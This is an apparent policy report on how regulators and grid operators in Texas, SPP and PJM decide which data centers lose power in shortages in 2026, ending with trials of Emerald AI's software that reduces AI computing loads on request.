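White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers in first net metering* (2026) describes the first case, which the commission decided on 24 July 2026. The developer Crusoe, in partnership with Google, planned a 260 MW data center behind the meter of a 265.5 MW wind farm. Another Crusoe data center, of 265 MW, shared the same connection and was already required to shut down in an emergency. The companies argued that requiring both data centers to shut down counted the wind farm twice.

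At full output, the wind farm would cover about half of the two data centers' demand. If only one data center shut down, the other would use nearly all the wind power and almost none would reach the grid. The commission wanted the wind farm's whole output available in an emergency, so it required both data centers to shut down. That reasoning is weaker on a calm evening, when the wind farm generates no power. The two data centers must still give up 525 MW, while others of the same size elsewhere in Texas could keep drawing power until utilities began firm load shedding.

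Crusoe also warned that shutting down within 30 minutes could damage servers and destroy data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk that the company had accepted in exchange for a faster connection. But it agreed that ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable. It will review the conditions after three to five years.

In the Crusoe case, the commission also protected the data center's neighbors by leaving its load out of the calculation of how much the two cooperatives involved must cut when ERCOT orders cuts. A large new customer otherwise increases its utility's share of those cuts, because the share is based on peak demand. Suppose a rural cooperative with a peak of 500 MW gains a 260 MW data center, and ERCOT orders every company to cut 5% of its peak. The cooperative's share rises from 25 MW to 38 MW, and if the data center stays on, the other customers bear all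 of it.

### Connecting early in the Southwest Power Pool

SPP, which operates the grid from North Dakota to parts of Texas, offers large customers an early connection if they accept non-firm service at first. FERC approved the basic study process in January 2026. The process applies to loads of 50 MW or more, according to Wright & Talisman's *The HILLs Have Ayes* (2026). In June, FERC approved the early connection, which SPP calls Conditional High Impact Large Load Service.

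SPP normally requires transmission customers to have enough generation to serve their load. Utility Dive explains that this generation often depends on network upgrades that take years. Under the conditional service, a data center can use available transmission capacity for up to seven years while it arranges firm service. A network built for its busiest hours has spare capacity at most other times, so the data center may run normally for much of the year.

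SPP offers the load quick studies and a quick connection in return for accepting possible cuts. Energy Central reports that SPP can make these cuts during grid emergencies or "other unforeseen conditions". A developer cannot estimate from that last phrase how many hours of power it might lose each year, whereas ERCOT's emergency levels have published triggers in megawatts and hertz.

The data center's low priority also lasts only until it has firm service, when it ranks equally with the towns around it. If the new generation and lines then prove inadequate, the towns' residents can lose power too.

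### Three services for data centers beside power plants

FERC took up the same problem in PJM, where data centers were seeking sites beside power plants. In December 2025, FERC found that PJM's tariff did not set clear terms for these data centers, and ordered new transmission services. FERC's *Order on Rehearing, Clarification, Compliance Filing, and Paper Hearing* (2026), issued on 18 June, settled many of the terms. FERC also opened the services to other customers with generators on their side of the meter, if they can limit what they draw from the grid. The services are separate from PJM's own plan to cut power to new data centers first.

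The table ranks the services from least to most exposed to cuts, based on National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

| Service | Place in the order | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Firm contract demand | Comparable to ordinary firm service | No switch to non-firm contract demand for five years |
| Interim network service | Before firm service | Until network upgrades are complete, when it becomes firm automatically |
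| Non-firm contract demand | Before firm service | PJM must propose a term |

PJM would cut the two non-firm services before calling on customers in its pre-emergency demand-reduction program. FERC found that PJM had not adequately explained which non-firm service should be cut first. The table puts non-firm contract demand last because it does not become firm service.

Firm contract demand protects only the amount the customer has reserved. Suppose a data center uses 300 MW, taking 200 MW from the power plant next door and reserving 100 MW from the grid. In a regional shortage, it keeps its 100 MW for as long as other firm customers keep theirs. But if the power plant fails, the data center must cut its use by 200 MW, even when the grid has power to spare. A customer may also reserve no grid power.

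FERC requires equipment that holds a site to its reserved amount, because penalties alone might not make customers comply. A customer that draws more pays twice the firm rate for each hour it exceeds the limit, and the money goes to customers that stayed within their limits. PJM proposed to remove a customer from the new services after one failure to follow an order to cut its power use, but FERC told PJM to wait until the second failure.

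PJM's transmission owners wanted to be able to charge as much for non-firm contract demand as for firm. FERC refused and told them to propose a lower maximum rate or discounts. A customer who agrees to be cut earlier should therefore pay less, as under an interruptible tariff.

None of the three services was available when FERC issued the June order. PJM proposed to start them on 1 June 2029 because it must first change its markets and software. FERC called the matter urgent and asked PJM to explain whether any of them could start sooner. It also told PJM to plan an annual report on the services and suggested that the report include how often and by how much PJM cuts power to non-firm customers in each zone.

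### Orders to the other grid operators

On the same day, FERC issued show-cause orders to all six regional grid operators under its authority: PJM, MISO, SPP, CAISO, and the operators in New England and New York. The orders, which do not cover ERCOT, require each operator to show that its tariff deals adequately with large loads or to propose changes.

The federal orders cover, among other subjects, service for flexible loads, meaning customers willing to limit their use under certain conditions. Utility Dive reports that FERC found most grid operators' rules insufficient and told them to write their own according to regional needs, rather than imposing the PJM services on everyone. The same data center could therefore lose power earlier or later depending on which side of a grid boundary it chose.

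### Federal orders to use backup generators

All these terms apply until the federal government declares an emergency. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935, allows the Secretary of Energy to order temporary changes in how companies generate and deliver electricity when demand rises suddenly or power runs short. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* (2026) says this power is broad enough to cover almost any temporary change in how the grid operates. Under amendments from 2015, an order can also override environmental limits while the emergency lasts.

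For most of this authority's history, the government used it on power plants and transmission lines. In January 2026, Energy Secretary Chris Wright told grid operators that he would also use it to make customers run their backup generators. Seven operators requested such orders for that winter's cold weather, and the Energy Department issued seven more during the summer.

PJM received a federal order on 30 June, during a heat wave. The Department of Energy's *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026) extended it from 3 to 7 July. It covered the PJM region, which includes all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia. The order let PJM direct data centers and other large sites to run their generators or batteries. PJM could do this as a last resort before declaring the third emergency level, at which it cuts power to firm customers,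 or after declaring it.

The order makes no exception for data centers that pay for firm service. If PJM calls on a data center's backup generators, the data center must supply its own power, which leaves more for other customers. A data center without backup generation keeps the priority set by its contract, because PJM has no generators to call on there.

The order exempts generators that serve critical needs, including those at hospitals, emergency call centers, water works and military sites. It also exempts gas pipelines and the facilities that gather gas from wells.

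Other summer orders added instructions to run particular power plants. PJM received one for 14 to 21 July, and SPP received one for 26 July to 3 August, according to the American Public Power Association (2026).

The October order came during mild weather, when operators schedule repairs. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) cites higher demand and many planned outages of power plants and lines. The order covered PJM from 13 to 16 October and used the same trigger for backup generators as in July. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, 2026) reported the order in The National on the day it took effect.

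The department estimates that more than 35,000 MW of backup generation sits unused nationwide. That figure does not show how much PJM could call on, or how quickly.

### How close the orders came to use

PJM had forecast a peak of about 162,860 MW for 2 July. According to the department's extension order, conditions during that evening's peak "nearly compelled" PJM to call on the backup generators, but it did not have to. If conditions had been slightly worse, data centers with firm contracts would have had to leave the grid before PJM cut power to any home.

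The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that backup generation ran in Florida in February, when the department issued three orders during unusually cold weather. But the Congressional Research Service wrote on 1 October that the extent of actual use in emergencies was unclear. The July order gave PJM a day after using any generators to send the department a list of them, but did not require anyone to publish the list. The department announced the October order before the period it covered, so the announcement cannot show whether PJM called on any generator.

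People who live near the generators also have an interest in that list, because many backup generators burn diesel. The July order required compliance with environmental rules, such as those on monitoring and reporting, only as far as was feasible. Senate Bill 6, by contrast, does not allow a customer to break emissions limits when ERCOT tells it to run its generators. A Texas data center that has used up its permitted hours would have to cut its demand instead.

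### Limits on the emergency power

In September 2026 a federal appeals court narrowed the Department of Energy's authority by striking down an order that had kept a Michigan coal plant open past its planned retirement. The court ruled that the law covers only "a grid-reliability risk that calls for an immediate response by DOE in particular." The department nevertheless issued another order for the same plant in November (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*).

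The July order on backup generators fits the court's test better than the coal order does. PJM asked for it, it lasted a few days, and the heat was already straining the grid. The October order is easier to question because the outages it cites were planned in advance. Under the department's 1981 rules, utilities are supposed to solve long-term supply problems themselves. If data centers keep adding demand faster than companies build power plants, a shortage during maintenance season becomes a long-term supply problem. Connection terms would then be a firmer basis for deciding who is cut than an order renewed every few weeks.

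## The PJM proposal to cut new data centers first, and its rejection

In August 2026, PJM asked FERC to approve a new first step in its emergency procedures. Before calling on the customers it pays to reduce demand in a shortage, PJM would have ordered cuts aimed at new data centers that had not brought new power supplies with them. FERC rejected the step on 9 October because parts of the plan appeared to intrude on retail service, which the states regulate, and PJM had not shown that the rest was fair. FERC kept only a definition of a large load and a registry, so a new data center with firm service still ranks equally with the homes around it in the order of cuts.

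### Data centers that connect without new capacity

PJM arranges much of its supply in advance through capacity auctions, in which power plants and other suppliers commit to be available for a year starting 1 June. In its August filing, PJM (2026) reported that the two most recent auctions fell short by 6,623 MW for 2027/28 and 6,831 MW for 2028/29. It expected peak demand to grow by 32,000 MW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for 30,000 MW of that. New plants and upgrades supplied only 525 MW in the later auction, according to the investor newsletter *FERC Told PJM You Cannot Curtail Your Way Out of a Shortage* (Gayed, 2026).

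The later shortfall was about 5% of the requirement, which includes a margin intended to limit shortages to about one every ten years. The shortfall shrinks that margin, which makes cuts more likely in a heat wave or a cold spell, but it will not cause PJM to run out of power on an ordinary day.

In August 2025, PJM first proposed a separate category for new data centers, called non-capacity-backed load. PJM would have connected these data centers without buying capacity for them and cut their power first when supplies ran short. Data center companies objected that PJM was singling them out and had no authority over retail customers. PJM dropped the compulsory version that autumn, but both objections came up again in 2026.

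PJM's independent market monitor doubted that such cuts would work. According to a November 2025 summary in Energy Central, it argued that PJM, unlike ERCOT, had no technical means of directing individual data centers as it directs power plants. The monitor's modeling indicated that capacity costs could rise from about $400 million to more than $5.4 billion if a tenth of the new AI load failed to cut back when needed. The monitor also filed a complaint asking FERC to establish that PJM could refuse to connect large loads it could not supply. FERC denied the complaint on 23 March 2026. According to RTO Insider, FERC found that PJM has to identify capacity shortfalls but does not have to solve them.

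By then PJM's board had chosen to connect the data centers under a policy it called "Connect and Manage". Its decision of 16 January let new large loads volunteer to bring their own generation and subjected the others to early cuts. The list of decisions in the letter from PJM (2026) placed those cuts before emergency demand response. A summary that PJM (2026) sent to FERC four days later placed them one step sooner, before *pre-emergency* demand response, and the August filing did the same.

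PJM's members could not agree on the details. On 30 June they voted on 11 proposals, and none won two-thirds support. The board told staff to file a version of its own, which PJM renamed Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

### Which data centers counted as large and new

PJM defined a large load as demand of at least 50 MW at a single electrical site. It said this was as much as 25,000 to 50,000 homes use, although ERCOT's figure for peak hours would give 12,500. A company might have avoided the definition by dividing a campus into several 40 MW buildings, so PJM counted affiliated facilities within one mile of each other as one site. It took the one-mile distance from a federal rule that prevents owners of small power plants from dividing them up in the same way.

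In its June show-cause order, FERC had suggested a narrower definition that covered only new commercial or industrial customers connected at more than 69 kilovolts and left out data centers that share a site with a power plant. PJM saw no need for a voltage limit and included data centers at shared sites. It also included existing data centers because it wanted them in the registry.

Only new large loads would have faced the early cuts. A large load would have counted as new if it entered service after 1 June 2027. Any growth after that date that took a smaller site over the large-load threshold would also have counted. If a 40 MW data center expanded to 90 MW, only the additional 50 MW would have been new load.

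The cutoff date could also move. If three consecutive years passed a test in the proposed tariff, presumably one of adequate capacity, PJM would have moved the cutoff to the start of the next year that failed it. Data centers from the first wave would then have had the same priority as everyone else, even if they had never brought any capacity.

PJM's plan excluded areas where a utility provides its own capacity instead of relying on the auctions. Two identical data centers in the PJM region could therefore have had different places in the priority order because their utilities obtained capacity differently.

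### How new capacity bought an exemption

A new data center could avoid the early cuts by contracting for enough new capacity to cover its peak demand. PJM wanted capacity that would last at least ten years and was "not repackaged", so a contract with an existing plant would not qualify. It proposed to count each plant at its expected contribution to reliability, which is lower than its maximum output.

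New capacity could cover part of a data center's load. Suppose a data center needs 300 MW and contracts with a new gas plant that PJM credits with 200 MW. Only the other 100 MW would have been exposed to being cut first, as Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen* also explains. A data center could get the same protection from a share of the backstop procurement, a one-time purchase of new capacity that PJM had proposed separately in July.

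PJM tied the early cuts to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which the White House introduced in March 2026. Companies that sign it promise to "build, bring, or buy" the generation their data centers need. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed by August. PJM presented the cuts as a way to deal with data centers that neither kept the pledge nor brought new capacity in some other way.

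But a company could keep the pledge and still risk being cut first for years, because a contract would have protected it only after the new capacity cleared an auction. Power plants take longer to build than data centers. In October 2026 Google agreed to buy 890 MW that Constellation will add by upgrading its nuclear plants. Gayed reports that the first upgrade should be ready by 2028 and the last by the end of 2032.

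PJM also wanted to stop buying capacity for new large loads that had none of their own, starting with the auction for 2029/30. Their demand would then no longer have raised the auction price that other customers pay. However, the change would have made early cuts more likely for the data centers, because PJM would have connected them to the grid without buying capacity to serve them.

### The new step in PJM's emergency procedure

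PJM could have ordered the cuts from 1 June 2027, but only in a year for which it had too little capacity, and only when operators expected reserves to run short or power flows to exceed the limits that prevent cascading outages. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), a fact sheet, shows where the new step would have gone. The table groups the steps by federal emergency level.

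| Level | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | **New: cuts aimed at uncovered new large loads**; then pre-emergency reductions by paid customers |
| 2 | Emergency reductions by paid customers; voluntary reductions; maximum output from power plants; use of all remaining resources |
| 2 or 3 | Reduction of nonessential use in buildings |
| 3 | Emergency use of backup generators; lower voltage; manual load shedding |

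The new step would have come before PJM applied the usual distinction between non-firm and firm customers. PJM would have sought reductions from a data center with no agreement to be paid for cutting its use, while a factory with such an agreement kept running.

A data center could have kept its servers running by switching to its backup generators. That switch could have come much sooner than under the federal emergency orders of 2026, which kept the generators as a last resort.

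### Who would have chosen the customers

PJM would have let each distribution utility choose which data centers had to cut back, under its state's rules. Before each year, PJM would have added up the uncovered new large load in each utility's area. That total would have been the most it could order the utility to cut under the new step. In an emergency, PJM would have given each utility a number of megawatts to cut.

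PJM already orders load shedding this way, but under the new step the choice of customers mattered more. Suppose one utility has 400 MW of uncovered data centers and its neighbor has none. PJM could order the first utility to cut 400 MW and the second to cut nothing. If the first utility's state has told it to start with data centers, its households keep their power. If the state has no such plan and the utility switches off ordinary feeders, its households lose power sooner than they would under the present rules, while the neighbor's households stay connected.

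PJM expected the states to prevent this by writing plans that cut uncovered data centers first. It offered to help them with model retail tariffs, and Virginia's utility commission had announced workshops on the subject. In its fact sheet, PJM told the public that new large loads without enough generation "would reduce their electricity use ahead of other customers", but the plan could not guarantee this because it depended on what 13 states and the District of Columbia decided.

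The proposed tariff also gave utilities less choice than PJM's explanation suggested. PJM wrote that utilities and states would decide which loads to reduce. Under the tariff text, however, utilities were to make the cuts "among the Eligible New Large Loads", PJM's term for the uncovered data centers. A utility that cut a residential feeder instead would arguably have violated the tariff.

PJM left most decisions about compensation to the states as well. It proposed a maximum rate for the reductions and offered to help collect the money. Each state would have decided whether data centers were entitled to payment and which retail customers would fund it, and a data center company could have waived the payment. Households in one state might therefore have helped pay a data center to cut back, while a similar data center in a neighboring state received nothing.

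### Whether new data centers are a separate class

The Federal Power Act prohibits undue discrimination, so a grid operator that treats customers differently must show a relevant difference between them. PJM argued that new large loads differed from its other customers because they were arriving faster than anyone could build power plants. The cuts would apply only in years when uncovered new loads had contributed to a capacity shortfall, and any data center could avoid them by bringing new capacity. In PJM's view, a customer that helps cause a shortage and declines to help solve it is in a different position from a household connected for decades.

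This is a good reason to distinguish data centers from households, but a weaker one for distinguishing new data centers from slightly older ones. If two 200 MW data centers opened without new capacity, one in May 2027 and the other in July, they would add equally to a shortage, but only the second would have faced early cuts. PJM wanted to avoid disrupting existing commercial arrangements, and a company that built under the old rules does have a claim to keep their protection. But that claim rests on the company's expectations, not on its data center's effect on the grid.

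The size limit raises a similar problem. Several unaffiliated 45 MW data centers in one district could together use far more power than a single 50 MW site, but none would have counted as a large load. PJM acknowledged that such clusters might need separate treatment and said it would keep discussing them with the industry.

PJM also noted that FERC had already approved SPP's conditional service, which likewise lets a data center connect before anyone has built the generation to serve it. But developers choose SPP's service, while PJM would have applied the early cuts automatically to every uncovered large load that connected after the cutoff. Some developers might have preferred to wait for firm service.

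### Whether the choice belongs to the states

In the United States, FERC regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales of power, while the states regulate sales to final customers. PJM argued that its plan respected this division by leaving the customers and the payments to the states, an approach it called "cooperative federalism".

To protect households, the plan had to ensure that the cuts reached the data centers, but to stay within federal authority, it had to leave the selection of customers to someone else. Giving the states more freedom made it less certain that data centers would be cut first, while specifying the data centers more closely made the plan look more like a federal rule for retail customers.

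FERC concluded that PJM had gone too far. In the passages of the order that Gayed quotes, FERC found that several provisions appeared to impose obligations directly on new large loads, most of which are retail customers, and would "dictate which retail customers taking retail service will be curtailed". The instruction to make the cuts among the eligible new large loads fits that description, even though PJM said it was leaving the choice to the states.

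### What FERC rejected and what it kept

FERC rejected both the early cuts and the rules for bringing new capacity. According to the law firm summary in Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Practice* (2026), it did so because either the proposals appeared to lie outside its jurisdiction or PJM had not shown them to be just, reasonable and free of undue discrimination. PJM's plan to leave uncovered data centers out of future capacity auctions also failed.

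FERC's discrimination finding was limited. *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that, in FERC's view, the plan "may be discriminatory." A company that proposes a tariff change has to justify it, and PJM had not done so. FERC did not rule that grid operators may never cut new data centers first. PJM could return with better evidence that new data centers are a separate class, but that would not give FERC authority over retail customers.

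Commissioner David Rosner agreed with the result and wrote separately. In its filing, PJM had cited his earlier statements in the SPP cases to support the principle that new large loads should bring capacity or accept cuts.

FERC accepted the registry and the 50 MW definition of a large load, effective 12 October. It could accept these without the rest of the proposal because PJM had agreed in advance to let it change or remove individual parts. PJM had also warned that some parts depended on others, as the auction change did on the rules for new capacity.

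### The order that applies now

PJM's existing procedure still applies, in which paid reductions come first and utilities shed load last. A data center that opens in June 2027 without new capacity will have the same priority as other firm customers, unless its state, its retail contract or a federal emergency order sets a different priority.

The ruling leaves the question largely to the states, as SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes. A state can have its own utilities plan to cut large loads first, as Texas partly did with Senate Bill 6. But unlike Texas, which has a grid almost to itself, PJM's states share one. If Virginia required its data centers to cut back early, the power they gave up would also help customers in Ohio, where data centers might not have to do the same. Each state therefore has some reason to wait for the others.

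FERC accepted the backstop procurement on 29 September but suspended it for five months, partly because of disagreement over who should pay. PJM had planned to start taking offers the next day, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. By November, utilities had lowered their forecasts of large loads, so the shortage may turn out smaller than PJM feared. According to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that PJM might need to buy as little as 630 MW instead of 6,800 MW. If the lower forecasts are right, the early cuts would have been needed less often. PJM also seems to have based a lasting change to the priority order on estimates that changed by thousands of megawatts within a few months.

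In November PJM answered FERC's show-cause order on large loads. It proposed a single one-year review of connection requests from both large loads and power plants, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would affect how quickly a data center connects, but would not in itself decide who loses power in a shortage.

Another part of PJM's response could lead to some data centers being cut before households. In August, *Show Cause for Large Loads Framework* (Bielak, 2026) outlined firm and non-firm transmission service for large loads in general, not just those beside power plants. PJM described the non-firm service as an option for customers willing and able to limit what they draw from the grid. A data center that chose it would have agreed to its place in the order of cuts, which would weaken the complaint of discrimination.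 The condition would also be part of a transmission service, which FERC regulates. But if few data centers chose non-firm service, most new demand would still rank equally with households.

### What the registry will contain

The registry had far more support than the cuts. Seven of the ten proposals that PJM's members made in June included a registry, including those from distribution companies, consumer advocates and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. In a July poll, 54 of 66 respondents agreed that PJM needed to register large loads so that data centers would pay for the capacity they required. One respondent could not see how PJM would protect other customers from cuts without a registry.

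Under PJM's August filing, the companies that sell power to large loads must report them. Distribution utilities add what they know, including any contract or state tariff that governs the customer. Each entry lists the site's location, size and type, its backup generators and their fuel, and the date each increment of demand entered service. PJM intended to use these dates to separate new load from old. It also intended to record how much new capacity each data center had brought.

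PJM proposed three levels of access:

- **PJM** holds the full registry and uses it for forecasts and emergency planning.
- **State commissions, utilities, power suppliers, transmission owners, the market monitor and FERC** may see the data, subject to PJM's confidentiality rules.
- **The public** gets totals on PJM's website, to the extent that those rules allow.

Residents could therefore learn roughly how much large load their area has, if PJM publishes totals by area. They could not look up whether a particular data center has diesel generators or has brought any new capacity. Companies have some reason to keep such details private, since a precise record of demand and expansion dates could help a competitor. That reason is weaker for companies that have signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge, because PJM wanted the registry to help FERC and the states monitor whether companies kept their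 promise. Under the proposed access rules, residents would have to rely on regulators for that information.

The registry has lost its main operational purpose, calculating how many megawatts PJM could order each utility to cut. It can still help PJM avoid counting the same project twice in its forecasts, and a state that wants data centers cut first can use it to find them. NERC is preparing a separate register. On 21 October it asked FERC to approve new categories for the owners and operators of computing loads, because it was concerned about how their equipment behaves on the grid. Registration with NERC would bring data centers under reliability oversight but would not give them a place in the priority order.

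## The Phoenix trial: software that cuts computing by customer contract

When connection terms or an emergency order require a data center to draw less power, someone must choose which computing jobs to slow or stop. In May 2025, at an Oracle data center in Phoenix, Arizona, the startup Emerald AI tested software that makes this choice. The software cut the power of one group of machines by a quarter for three hours. People had decided beforehand how much each job could slow down. Those limits imitated customer contracts, but the jobs were test work and no customer had agreed to the limits.

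### Two evenings in May

*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes a cluster of 256 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. Emerald's partners included Oracle, the chipmaker NVIDIA and Salt River Project, a Phoenix utility. The trial was part of DCFlex, a program on flexible data centers run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the power industry.

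Salt River Project and the other local utility, Arizona Public Service, set the requirements. The cluster had to lower its power by 25% over 15 minutes, hold that level for three hours and ramp back up over another 15 minutes without exceeding its earlier use. It did this on 1 May during Arizona Public Service's peak demand and on 3 May during Salt River Project's. The signal to cut power was a demand forecast from the company Amperon, so the trial did not test an order from a control room. According to Latitude Media's *Nvidia and Oracle tapped this startup to flex a Phoenix data center*, peak tests of this kind come with 24 hours' notice.

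Another test replayed California's shortage of August 2020, with a 15% cut followed by a further 10%. The team ran 33 experiments in all, with 212 jobs. The software met every power target, and no job slowed by more than its limit.

The trial involved little power. At about 400 watts per chip, the GPUs could draw roughly 100 kilowatts together, and a quarter of that would supply about six Texas homes at peak hours. The cut applied only to this cluster, although Latitude Media describes it as a cut to the whole data center's power.

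### Four tiers of permitted slowdown

Cloud computing companies promise customers a certain level of performance in contracts called service-level agreements. Emerald's version assigns each job a tier, which limits how much the job's average speed may drop over three to six hours. The researchers and Databricks, a software company, put together four mixes of training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and inference (running a finished model). The table shows how many of the cluster's 32 eight-GPU machines ran jobs in each tier. The last row shows how much speed the cluster would lose if every job slowed to its limit.

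| Tier | Largest loss of speed | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Mix 3 | Mix 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None | 6 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Flex 1 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Flex 2 | 25% | 6 | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| Flex 3 | 50% | 20 | 14 | 16 | 20 |
| Whole cluster | | 36% | 25% | 35% | 38% |

The researchers assigned the tiers themselves, after asking their industry partners what customers usually expect. Similar work could end up in different tiers. Inference with one of Meta's language models was in Flex 0 in three of the mixes, but in Mix 3 it was spread over the other tiers, and some of it could lose half its speed. Such differences make practical sense because a person waiting for a chatbot's answer notices a delay that would not matter in an overnight batch of documents.

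The tiers also limited how much the cluster could reduce its power use. If power fell exactly in step with speed, a 25% cut in Mix 2 would slow every flexible job to its limit. In practice the software could cut power further within those limits, because a modest cut in a chip's power usually slows it relatively little. A job whose speed is averaged over six hours can also slow down more during a three-hour event and still meet its limit.

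### What the software was free to decide

Once the tiers were fixed, the software had to find a combination of slowdowns that saved enough power:

1. Before the experiments, the team measured how each job's speed changed with its power.
2. A simulator used these measurements to compare possible plans and recommend one that met both the power target and the job limits. Its power predictions were typically off by about 4.5%.
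3. The software carried out the plan by lowering the chips' power limits, pausing jobs or running them on fewer chips. Training jobs saved their progress before a pause, so they could resume later.

Training a new model slowed more under moderate power limits than fine-tuning or inference did, so the same power saving could slow one job more than another.

The researchers also chose the rule for dividing the slowdown. Under the rule they call Greedy, the software starts with the most flexible jobs and affects as few as possible. Under Fair, it spreads the slowdown across jobs in proportion to what their tiers allow. Suppose four jobs use equal amounts of power, one in each tier, and the cluster must cut its power by 10%. If power falls in step with speed, the rules give these results:

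| Job | Speed lost under Greedy | Speed lost under Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Flex 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Flex 1 | 0% | 4.7% |
| Flex 2 | 0% | 11.8% |
| Flex 3 | 40% | 23.5% |

The team used Fair in both utility events. In the wider experiments, Greedy with pausing affected the fewest jobs, while Fair with lower power limits kept the average speed highest. Neither rule pauses or slows Flex 0 jobs, so a customer's choice of tier can matter more than the rule.

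In this example the tiers allow a total cut of only about 21%. If a utility asked for 25%, the data center would have to break its promise either to the utility or to a customer. Colangelo and colleagues treated the job limits as conditions the software had to meet, which suggests that the utility would get less than it asked for. A utility that had connected a data center early because of its flexibility would want its request to take priority over those limits. This conflict never arose in the experiments, because the software could always meet both the job limits and the requested cut.

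### London: surprise signals and a replay of 2019

A trial in London in December 2025 was harder in several ways. *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, 2026) describes a cluster of 96 newer NVIDIA chips that drew 130 kilowatts at a data center owned by Nebius, a cloud company. EPRI and National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, sent 22 events through an online portal over five days, some without warning. The events set more than 200 power targets, and the cluster met all of them.

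The software had no advance information about when jobs would start or finish, and it learned how they responded to power limits as they ran. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tiers came from priorities already in the cluster's job scheduler. An operator that adopts the software this way uses a ranking made for allocating chips to rank jobs for power cuts. A customer who accepted low priority to get cheaper computing may not have expected it to apply to power cuts too.

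During a 10% cut that lasted more than ten hours, the highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal performance, while the software delayed or slowed less urgent work. The jobs were mainly fine-tuning, which tolerates delay much better than a live chatbot.

One event replayed the British power failure of 9 August 2019, and the cluster cut its power by 30% within 40 seconds. In 2019 the relays opened 76 seconds after the lightning strike, so a data center this fast would have needed a signal within about the first half minute to help before then. Matching the 892 MW that the relays cut would also have taken some 23,000 clusters of this size.

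National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* estimates that the more than 6,000 MW of data centers it expects by 2030 could cut their demand by over 2,000 MW when needed. That is about a third of their power, close to what the London cluster cut while running flexible test jobs. Data centers that mostly answer live requests might be able to cut much less. EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)* calls the London trial small-scale and notes that Nebius took the cluster out of production for it.

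The deepest cut in London was 40%, but under a British non-firm connection the network company can cut a customer's entire supply, typically without compensation. Anuja Ratnayake of EPRI told Latitude Media that some grid planners wanted more field data on data centers going entirely offline. She said going offline would require flexible cooling and backup power as well as flexible computing. In a complete cut, a Flex 0 job can therefore keep its full speed only if the data center has its own power or moves the job elsewhere.

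### Who had money in the result

Ten of the Phoenix paper's 15 authors worked for Emerald. Another worked for NVIDIA, whose venture arm had invested in Emerald. Emerald announced more than $24 million in funding on the day it released the Phoenix results, according to NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. National Grid's venture arm also holds a stake, so one of the two organizations sending the signals in London had a financial interest in the response. Dina (2026), *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down*, reported that by August 2026 Emerald had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion.

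These interests give little reason to doubt the power readings. Utilities set the targets in Phoenix, and Nebius supplied its own meter data in London. The claim that customers would barely notice is weaker, because Emerald and its partners chose the jobs. In Phoenix they also decided how much slowdown each job could tolerate, and a paying customer might have refused Flex 3.

The commercial case also depends on how often data centers would have to cut back. The Phoenix paper cites estimates that the United States could connect up to 100,000 MW of new data centers without building many new power plants or lines if those centers cut their use by about a quarter for up to 200 hours a year. The paper describes this as "far less than 1% of the time", but 200 hours is 2.3% of a year. A data center with a steady load would give up about 0.6% of its annual electricity use. Two evenings in early May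 are little evidence of how customers would react to 200 such hours.

### Santa Clara and Virginia

In April 2026 Silicon Valley Power, the city-owned utility of Santa Clara, California, announced a pilot with Emerald at a data center where NVIDIA runs AI work. The site uses several megawatts, far more than the clusters in Phoenix and London, and the utility sends the signals. In the announcement, the city manager looked forward to the results, while NVIDIA's head of sustainability said the pilot already "proves" that the approach works.

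Nico Procos, the utility's director, told Schuk in *At SVP, AI Drives Electricity Demand* that if the utility needs to cut 50 MW, it may have to switch off a feeder that carries 200 MW and serves three or four data centers. With the software, the utility asks for a specific reduction in megawatts, and the data center reduces work it has designated as flexible. Emerald has no direct connection to the utility's equipment. If a data center fails to respond, the utility still has to switch off the feeder.

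Data centers join voluntarily and can get more capacity in return. Emerald's chief executive, Varun Sivaram, said the utility could not fit any more data centers on its system unless they were flexible. A company that needs to expand in Santa Clara may therefore have little choice but to join. Procos expects the arrangement to help the utility meet existing commitments until it can build more infrastructure, but does not expect it to change the utility's long-term plans.

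EPRI scheduled a much larger test for late 2026 at Aurora, a 96 MW site in Manassas, Virginia. RTO Insider's *DCFlex* lists Aurora as a joint project of NVIDIA, Emerald, EPRI and PJM. The site is more than 700 times the size of the London cluster, and its operators will have to coordinate cooling with computing across thousands of chips. In a separate project, the data center company Verrus worked with a federal laboratory on a 70 MW testbed and cut load using equipment other than GPUs, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*.

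Trabish (2026) reported in *Data centers are ready to negotiate flexibility for speed* that utilities and data centers still lacked common operating guidelines in June 2026. EPRI had published a framework that March with five classes, based on factors such as how much notice a site needs and how deeply and for how long it can cut its power use. More than 50 organizations support the framework, including NERC, MISO and SPP. The classes describe what the grid receives, while the data center decides whose work slows down.

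### Customers, their users and the neighbors

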